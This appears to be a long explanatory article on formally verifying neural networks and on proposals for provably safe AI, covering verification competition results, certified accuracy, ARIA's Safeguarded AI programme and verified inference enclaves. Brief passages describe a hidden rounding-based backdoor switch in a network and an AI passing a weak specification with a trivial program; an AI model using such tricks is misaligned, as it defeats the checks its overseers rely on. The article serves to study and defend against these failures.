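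The networks with the richest properties have few inputs. One benchmark contains a 275-parameter network that models a small drone and its controller. Tools must prove that an energy-like quantity keeps falling, so that the drone settles instead of tumbling. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 of these problems.

Developers can sometimes reduce a question about pictures to one with few inputs. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, researchers joined a picture generator to the steering network. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that control the surroundings. Nine verification tools solved all 60 problems. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, and a real camera may capture others.

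### Wrong answers from the tools

Verification tools are programs and can have bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 gave wrong answers or failed to back up a claimed counterexample:

| Tool | Wrong answers or invalid counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These counts don't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples. Invalid counterexamples are much less dangerous, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. Agate's developer attributes its errors to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT made 86 of its errors on the sentence classifier. Its 963 correct answers there earned 9,630 points, but the penalties for its errors came to 12,900, so the benchmark added nothing to its score.

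α,β-CROWN made its one mistake on SoundnessBench, a benchmark built to catch such errors. Its designers train networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. For most other problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof comes to light only if another tool finds a counterexample.

On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 pictures and α,β-CROWN for 123 (62%). The benchmark's designers had removed the pictures for which an attack had found a counterexample, so a faulty tool that reported every property as proven would probably have scored 100% too. ACT also solved only 25% of the CIFAR-100 problems, so α,β-CROWN's 62% on the vision transformers is the safer estimate of what tools can do.

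A more reliable remedy is for each tool to output a proof that a small, separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition.

### Certified accuracy on standard image sets

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a tool can also prove that no allowed change alters the label. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture:

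| Pictures and allowed change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

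A change of 8/255 is hard for a person to notice, yet a network trained to withstand it misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered pictures. Progress at this level has also been slow. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified about 32% of CIFAR-10 pictures, less than four percentage points below the best network here. Other designs, such as SortNet, may do better at 8/255.

The true figure for the wide network at 2/255 could be between 60% and almost 75%, because the tool timed out on many pictures. The 2,994 timeouts across all six networks used about 35 days of computing without producing a result.

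Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit avoid this search, because one ordinary run gives both the label and the guarantee. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the guarantee proves only that the label is stable. If the network confidently mislabels a picture, the guarantee means that it will also give the same wrong label to slightly altered versions of that picture.

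*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes image classifiers built to limit how much a change in the input can change the output. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters. These have one to two billion, and certified accuracy kept rising with size. Their layers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. Each layer's limit is therefore 1, and multiplying the limits for many layers still gives 1.

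The matrices are hard to keep orthogonal during training. Earlier methods rebuilt them from other parameters at every step, which took a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues instead rotate each matrix slightly at each step and correct the accumulated rounding errors after each pass through the training data. The network combines information from neighbouring parts of a picture by shifting some of its values sideways, up or down.

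On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, their networks improve certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks for changes of total length 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a typical ImageNet picture, a change of that length would alter each number by only about 0.66/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The design leaves out attention because nobody has a simple way to limit how fast attention changes with its input. The guarantee that takes the least compute for large networks is therefore unavailable for ordinary language models, which use attention.

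### Why attention is difficult

Attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the input. If a number a lies between −1 and 1, then a × a lies between 0 and 1. But a tool that treats the two factors as independent gets a range from −1 to 1. Errors like this grow from layer to layer.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks such products exactly by representing them as polynomials, and also uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights of three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. These ranges alone would allow the first two weights to both be 0.5. But the third is at least 0.2, so if the first is 0.5, the second can be at most 0.3. The first token therefore always leads the second by at least 0.2.

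To analyze a whole model, researchers calculated how each internal value responds to small changes in the input, kept only the most important directions of change, and used an error term to cover the rest. They used this method to test whether GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, would still choose the same next token after small changes to its *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent the text's tokens.

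The method certified 45 of 50 texts when it considered only the 20 most likely tokens as alternatives, and 20 of 50 when it considered all 50,257. These results aren't complete proofs because the error term is estimated from samples and then doubled for safety, although a strong attack found no exceptions. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, checking only which token gets the most attention in the second layer took about 45 minutes per eight-token text.

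The allowed change was 0.002 for each number in an embedding. By the researchers' calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates don't cover replacing a single word.

### Changes in wording

The competition's sentence-classifier task covers larger changes. Its designers took questions that ask a chatbot whether it is human, citing an EU rule that chatbots must disclose that they aren't, and questions that ask for medical advice. They reworded each sentence in several ways, used an existing language model to convert the rewordings into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those points. The tool has to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly.

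The property held for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and failed for the other 662. Some failures may occur only at points that no real sentence would produce, and a new rewording could fall outside the box. The proof covers only the 4,000-parameter classifier, not the language model that produces its input numbers. A verified classifier like this could still filter the messages that reach a chatbot.

Researchers who study a model's internals often train a simpler network to imitate one layer with features that people can label, such as "dangerous germs". An auditor can then read these features instead of the layer's raw numbers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses verification to calculate how far such an imitation can differ from the real layer in GPT-2 when synonyms replace words in the text.

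Training the imitation with verification in mind reduced the proven maximum drift by about 90% in one layer. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 under every allowed change. An auditor who relied on the labels could therefore assign different meanings to a sentence and its paraphrase.

Part of the problem is GPT-2 itself, which changed its most likely next token for 21% of the texts in which a synonym replaced a single word. Even a better verifier couldn't prove that the prediction is stable in these cases.

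Each of these proofs covers a single layer. To verify a whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose choosing a box of allowed values for each block of layers and proving that the output of one block always falls within the next block's box. For now, the boxes they can work with are too small, at about a fifth of the required size at GPT-2's sixth layer.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

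Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used knowledge of how a network works to shorten proofs of its accuracy. Their transformers have a single attention layer and pick the largest number from a list. Running such a network on every possible list would prove how accurate it is. There are about 17 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, but about 10³⁶ lists of 20.

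A researcher may discover that the network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. To prove a minimum accuracy in the simplest case, a program then only has to compare the attention for about 2,000 pairs of numbers and check that the network copies each number correctly. This minimum is usually below the true accuracy because the proof uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

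Gross and colleagues identify small errors with no recognisable structure as the main obstacle. Suppose the explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which can change a score by up to 0.1. If they were random, they would mostly cancel out and change the score by about 1 or less, but a worst-case proof has to allow for all of them pushing the score in the same direction, which could change it by 10.

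*Evaluating Explanations (2025)* describes how this also tests explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a higher guaranteed accuracy with a shorter proof. But the original experiments left out two standard parts of a language model: the layers between attention layers, which hold many of its weights, and the step that rescales values between layers.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers (2026)* verifies a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2, after changing the model. It replaces a mechanism that handles quotation marks with a short program and then adjusts the model around it, so the paper's proofs don't apply to the original GPT-2. A solver proved that the resulting circuit behaves as specified on 1,280 fixed prompts and that small changes to the model's internal values don't change the circuit's decisions.

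### Guarantees for one prompt at a time

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) checks a single prompt rather than every prompt in a range, which lets it work with ordinary language models. It explores the possible replies as a branching tree and adds up their probabilities. Suppose the replies found so far to be harmless account for 60% of the probability, those found to be harmful for 10%, and those it hasn't finished exploring for 30%. The chance of a harmless reply must then be between 60% and 90%, and further exploration narrows these bounds.

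In tests on five language models and three safety tasks, this method found up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on random samples, while running the model fewer times. It needs a program that can check whether a reply has the property.

The results for single prompts can also support a statistical certificate. If 1,000 prompts drawn at random from a service's traffic all pass, the calculation used in randomised smoothing gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.31% of prompts from the same traffic would pass. For a service with ten million requests a day, that still allows up to 69,000 failures a day. The certificate also does not cover an attacker who searches for a prompt unlike the usual ones.

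### The distance to a deployed chatbot

Llama 4 Maverick has about 3,200 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Image networks with over a billion parameters can be certified if their design allows it, so the range of possible inputs may be a bigger obstacle than size. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, and a certificate for tiny changes to one text doesn't cover any other prompt.

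A chatbot also writes hundreds of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. A proof that the first token stays the same doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reply will. Even if someone could write down exactly what properties people want from a chatbot, those properties would be far more complex than "the next token stays the same."

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their results, so a property proven for the exact network can fail in the deployed one.

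The competition had to deal with this because tools and referees also round. For example, a network that outputs the absolute value of its input satisfies the property that its output is at most 1 for inputs between −1 and 1. But if the referee lets inputs exceed the limits by 0.0001, a tool could submit 1.00005 as a "counterexample". Earlier competitions allowed such tolerances, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be marked correct.

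In 2026, the organisers began to require that a counterexample's input meet the limits exactly. They run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program, and check the output. If the output clearly violates the property, they accept the counterexample. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a rival tool that reported a proof of the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because ONNX Runtime also rounds, and another version or chip could give a different result in a borderline case.

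A tool can also make rounding errors in its own calculations. α,β-CROWN uses ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU, though it can also use a GPU for speed.

Even a verification tool that made no rounding errors could be wrong about a deployed network, because the chip running the network rounds its results. For example, 512 − 512 + 1 is 1 in exact arithmetic, but in bfloat16 it is 0 if the chip adds −512 and 1 first. A malicious developer could use this sum as a switch that activates hidden behaviour only on chips that add in that order. A proof based on exact arithmetic would correctly conclude that the switch never activates, but customers could still be exposed to the hidden behaviour.

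A safety margin can help guard against accidental rounding errors. If a tool proves that an output is at most 0.99, a rounding error below 0.01 can't push it above 1. To rely on this margin, the developer needs an upper bound on the rounding error that holds for every order in which the chip might add the numbers. For a deep network, this worst-case bound can be far larger than the errors that normally occur.

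Integer models like the ones that cryptographic provers use would avoid the problem, because integers add up to the same total in any order. But these models round their intermediate values to whole numbers, which introduces jumps, and results on the traffic-sign networks suggest that verification tools struggle with functions that jump.

### Use in aviation

Aircraft are a natural first use for these proofs because some of the networks are small and manufacturers need a certification authority's approval before using them in safety-critical functions. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, supplied the competition with three networks of 60,000 to 262,000 parameters each. These networks use sensor readings to estimate how long a part such as a bearing or a pump will last. Airlines could use the estimates to schedule repairs, and pilots could see them during a flight.

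The company wants to know whether the estimate stays stable when some readings change by 5% to 40%, whether it moves in the right direction when they change steadily, and whether it stays in the expected range under given conditions. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17.

In the competition report, Collins calls such checks a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions, which matters for approval. Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a joint report on formal methods in 2023. A proof would be one part of the evidence, because the approving authority must also be satisfied that the properties are the right ones and that the sensors supply the inputs the proof assumes.

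Larger aviation networks are further from being approved this way. The competition also included a Collins network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, and four tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties.

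## Can proof reach the behaviour of a frontier model?

Nobody can prove that a frontier model's replies will always be harmless, and the tools that verify networks directly are far from being able to. Some researchers therefore propose leaving the network unverified and adding a checker that would let an action or a program through only if it came with a proof of safety. Engineers can already prove useful things about software and simple machines, where they can define "safe" exactly, but they cannot define it exactly for a chatbot's advice.

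### Proofs from a system nobody trusts

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that people could use proofs from an AI system they don't trust, because a false proof will fail the check however intelligent the system is. Finding a proof can mean searching an enormous number of possible strings of symbols, but checking one is quick. A complete checker for MetaMath, a language for formal mathematics, is only 300 lines of Python.

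Tegmark and Omohundro want programs to carry such proofs, an idea from the 1990s called *proof-carrying code*. A chip would run a program only after checking its proof. Secure hardware would apply similar checks to drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories. A terrorist trying to release an engineered virus would then have to get past separate checks on the design software, the chips running it, the synthesiser and the drones.

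"Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI" presents mathematical proof as the only way to control AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property holds in all of them, a proof of it exists. If no proof exists, there must be a way to violate the property, and a capable enough attacker may find it. This reasoning is valid for a complete mathematical description of a machine. But the proof could be too long for anyone to find, and a description of a real machine could leave out something an attacker can use.

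Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the programs people deploy this way will not be neural networks, whose workings are too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover a method and then rewrite it as ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automated tool studied a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code that did the same thing. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly. Rewriting everything a language model can do would be far harder.

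### Checking the action instead of the network

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, let the network stay as it is. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, surrounds it with three components:

| Component | What it does | For a self-driving car | For a DNA synthesiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes what could happen after each output | Other road users, the weather and the car's own parts | How the structure of a molecule relates to disease |
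| Safety specification | States which outcomes are acceptable | A ranked set of driving rules | No sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or poison |
| Verifier | Produces a proof, or an upper limit on the chance of failure | The car obeys the rules in every scenario in the model | The risk from this sequence is below a set limit |

To see how the components fit together, suppose an AI system decides each minute how much water to pump into a tank. The specification requires the level to stay between 10 and 100. The world model predicts that households will draw between 0 and 3 units in the next minute. With the level at 95, the AI proposes pumping in 4 units. The new level would be between 96 and 99, so the verifier accepts. If the AI proposes 6, the level could reach 101, so the verifier rejects the proposal and a simple backup program pumps nothing.

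The verifier must also make sure that a safe choice will remain next time. In this example one always will, because pumping nothing is safe when the tank is nearly full and pumping 3 is safe when it is nearly empty. All of this holds however the AI's proposal was produced, even if it came from a language model or a saboteur.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to be easier than proving things about the network, because the rules of a domain are often simpler than a system that acts well in it. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

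One proposed scale ranks verifiers from level 0, with no guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Only the top three levels count as strong guarantees. The lowest of these three requires knowing how much of the range of possible situations the verifier has not yet covered. Ordinary tests and automated attacks rank below all three.

They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) draws a different lesson from structural engineering, where models estimate how likely a structure is to fail and nobody treats those estimates as guarantees.

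### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formula that defines harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to determine what the AI believes.

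A simpler rule may fail once a capable system looks for ways around it. For example, "never recommend more than the maximum dose" would allow a dangerous combination of two drugs, each at a permitted dose. Misinformation is even harder to specify. As Dickson points out, an authentic photograph can mislead out of context, and a chatbot's developer cannot know where a reply will end up.

Supporters have several answers. Developers can choose rules that are stricter than necessary, which block some harmless actions but let no harmful ones through. They can also specify the behaviour of a whole system. For example, engineers can formally define a collision, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. AI could also help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict.

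These answers work best where harm can be defined physically, as with a collision. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should aim for. But developers can improve a model's behaviour on average by training it on rough human judgements, whereas a valid proof based on a rough specification can guarantee the wrong thing.

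### Modelling the world

In the tank example, the proof fails if a pipe bursts or heavy rain gets in, because the world model includes neither. Dickson makes the same point with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain flaws in its software, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself, or even whether a faulty transistor would stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave roughly 80% of the risk.

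An earlier objection is that a safety proof might become irrelevant when scientists next revise the laws of physics. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised it, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physical theories are accurate enough for the conditions in which AI systems operate. They concede that physics alone is not enough, since whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

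Their broader reply is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing. The model can include its own uncertainty too. If the chance that it is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan with a proof of safety over n steps should be safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.1%, this gives 99% for ten steps but only 37% for 1,000. Such a guarantee is therefore much more useful for a short task than for weeks of unsupervised work by an AI agent.

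Living things are especially hard to model. According to Dickson, one of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and predicting the effects of a new virus precisely could mean simulating all of them for years. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says such proofs would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

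Not all of Dalrymple and colleagues' proposals need such a simulation. One of the less ambitious ones is a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which engineers could build by checking each order against a list. This check would be useful, but it might miss a new virus, one of the dangers that most concern Dickson.

For human behaviour, they suggest that the model allow a range of actions without predicting which one a person will take, as the tank model does for households. This works only if the range is narrow. If the model allows a reader to do anything with a chatbot's answer, almost no answer will pass.

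### Whether the proof matches the system

Even with a perfect proof, a customer has to know that it describes the machine in use. Dickson argues that checking this for a DNA synthesiser would require taking it apart and inspecting it repeatedly. For a chatbot on the internet, Dickson sees no way to be certain that the proof matches the system actually running.

Cryptographic proof and attestation remove part of the objection about chatbots. But neither can show that a synthesiser has no hidden wiring, so inspectors would still need to check physical devices.

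Systems and their surroundings also change. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, for example. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a backup controller if events no longer fit the world model. In a car, the backup has to be able to stop the car safely. They also propose approving a system for a limited period, after which it would need a new check. The proof never relied on the neural network, so replacing the network need not invalidate it. A change in the world might, and the monitor has to detect that change before someone gets hurt.

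Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-built verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. One reason is that developers who confined themselves to such tools would lose commercially to those offering generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues think this disadvantage would shrink because developers could reuse specifications and methods for each new system.

### How ARIA's programme changed

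Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme, originally directed by Dalrymple, that is based on these ideas. In 2024, ARIA planned to build a gatekeeper that would let AI help run things like energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build a consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only in this way.

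In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded expectations, so models would probably gain most of the abilities the project was meant to develop without it.

ARIA later dropped the next round of physical applications as well. According to the programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had started from the possibility that companies would not make high-risk models openly available, but this turned out to be wrong. In the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the new director, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann moved the £18 million to general tools for writing and checking proofs, and made cybersecurity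 the first application.

Software is a better target for proof because an attack over a network consists only of sending data to a program. If developers specify everything the program may do and prove that it does nothing else, the attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit. In a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people aboard.

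So far, ARIA has mainly produced theory, models and new projects. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory teams, many of which are developing mathematical languages for describing systems and their specifications. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million, and their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. In December 2026, the ARIA page reported no finished verified system from these eight projects. The programme ends in late 2027.

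ARIA does not present these changes as evidence that gatekeepers cannot work. But most of its new money goes to software, where even critics such as Dickson accept that proofs are useful. Success in software would not settle the dispute over whether proofs can also cover people and biology.

### The price of a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depended on AI becoming much better at finding proofs. In 2023, the best result they could cite was a system that proved 82.6% of the theorems in MetaMath's collection. AI now writes computer-checked proofs of major open problems in mathematics, so they were right to expect this improvement.

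Verifying software used to take a huge amount of work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, it took about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the small core of an operating system. That is about 340 lines per person-year, or one or two per working day.

The call also cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, which measured how often ready-made language models could write a program together with a valid proof:

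| Language | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Dafny, which automates much of the proving | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 44% |
| Lean, also used for mathematics | 27% |

Current models would probably do better. Anthropic's 2026 proofs for 123 open-source libraries show that AI can also verify software that people already use.

Large projects are still expensive. ARIA expects each team of two to four people to spend up to £200,000 on computing in every eight-week cycle. The eight projects will receive an average of £2.75 million each. If an engineer costs £100,000 a year, verifying seL4 would have cost about as much as one of these projects. A team that verified only one system of that size would have saved years but spent about the same amount of money.

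### The right property to prove

The benchmark supplied the specifications, so its results do not show whether AI can write good ones. Even a simple specification can leave out a necessary requirement. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification. The developer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

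Dalrymple argues in ARIA's interview that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because the program has to be correct in every case. The empty-list program shows the limit of this argument, because it would pass a proof check against the weak specification but fail almost any test.

No program can check whether a specification captures everything people meant, even though a small one can check a proof. AI can suggest missing cases, but a person has to decide whether they matter. Dalal ran into this problem when verifying VEIL with Claude, and Ammann expects it to become widespread. As AI takes over the proving, people have to rely more on the specifications and assumptions, so ARIA is funding tools to help people write and examine them.

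ARIA also plans to have a separate team attack each verified system for a week per cycle. An attack can succeed despite a valid proof, because the specification may be incomplete or the developers may have overlooked a route into the system. The flaw may also be in a layer the proof doesn't cover. A compiler can introduce a flaw into correct source code, and the manuals that define processor behaviour are often ambiguous.

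### Verified software that keeps no data

Even an enclave does not guarantee zero data retention. Kang describes an incident in November 2026 at Phala, a company that offers protected inference, in which an attacker could read requests even though the hardware worked as designed. Kang's group had also audited six enclave-based services and found nine recurring kinds of failure. For instance, verification could pass when the service ran the wrong model.

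The group's new project, Confine, uses formal verification to prove what the software in the enclave does with a prompt. It includes two designs:

| | Verity | Bastion |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A service designed for verification | llama2.c, an existing program, unmodified |
| Model | Qwen3-0.6B | Any weights with the layout of Llama-2-7B |
| What the proofs show | A successful reply depends only on the current request and the approved model, and goes back through that customer's encrypted channel | The compiled program cannot create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private channel |

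Verity's property can be written as a short equation. If R(h, q) is the reply to request q after the server has handled earlier requests h, then

R(h, q) = R(h′, q)

for every pair of histories h and h′. This rules out a subtle kind of leak. Suppose Alice sends a medical record, and the server later reuses the same memory for Bob. If the program reads some of Alice's old entries in the KV cache, they could affect Bob's reply. Every memory access could be valid, so a proof of ordinary memory safety would miss the problem.

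The proofs protect customers only if the hardware withstands attacks such as TEE.fail, the customer's software checks the attestation before it sends a prompt, and the mathematical description of the compiled code matches what the processor does. Bastion's property also doesn't cover the program that reads from the private channel, so that program could save everything it receives.

Both designs are far from a commercial service. Qwen3-0.6B is nearly 700 times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick, and llama2.c is much simpler than the software that large providers run on GPUs.

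Bastion's guarantee holds for any weights that fit the layout, so the program could not write a file whether the model was a careful assistant or had been trained to give dangerous advice. Kang's group could prove this because the property concerns the software around the model, where "does not write a file" has an exact meaning. No similar proof could show that the advice is good, since that depends on the weights and on what the reader does with the advice.

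### What would change each side's mind

Critics would have reason to reconsider if someone verified all the software that serves a frontier model and skilled attackers failed to make the software leak prompts. ARIA's cybersecurity projects could provide similar evidence by the end of 2027. But such evidence would mainly strengthen the case for verified software.

To show that proof can cover actions in the physical world, supporters would need a gatekeeper that runs something like part of an electricity grid for several years. They would have to publish the guaranteed limit on failures in advance, and failures would have to stay within it, including during events nobody had planned for. Dickson argues that if such guarantees were practical, examples would already exist, so even one good example would count against the objection.

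For a chatbot's behaviour, the hardest test would be of the specification. Several teams could independently write a formal definition of, for example, unacceptable help with making a weapon. Other people would then look for plainly dangerous replies that the definitions allow and harmless replies that they forbid. If the definitions agreed on nearly all new cases and held up under this testing, much of the argument that harm cannot be specified would fail.

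Supporters should become more doubtful if attackers keep breaking verified systems through gaps in their specifications, even though the proofs remain valid. They should also worry if AI keeps proving harder theorems but models of people and disease don't become accurate enough for anyone to rely on a proof about them.
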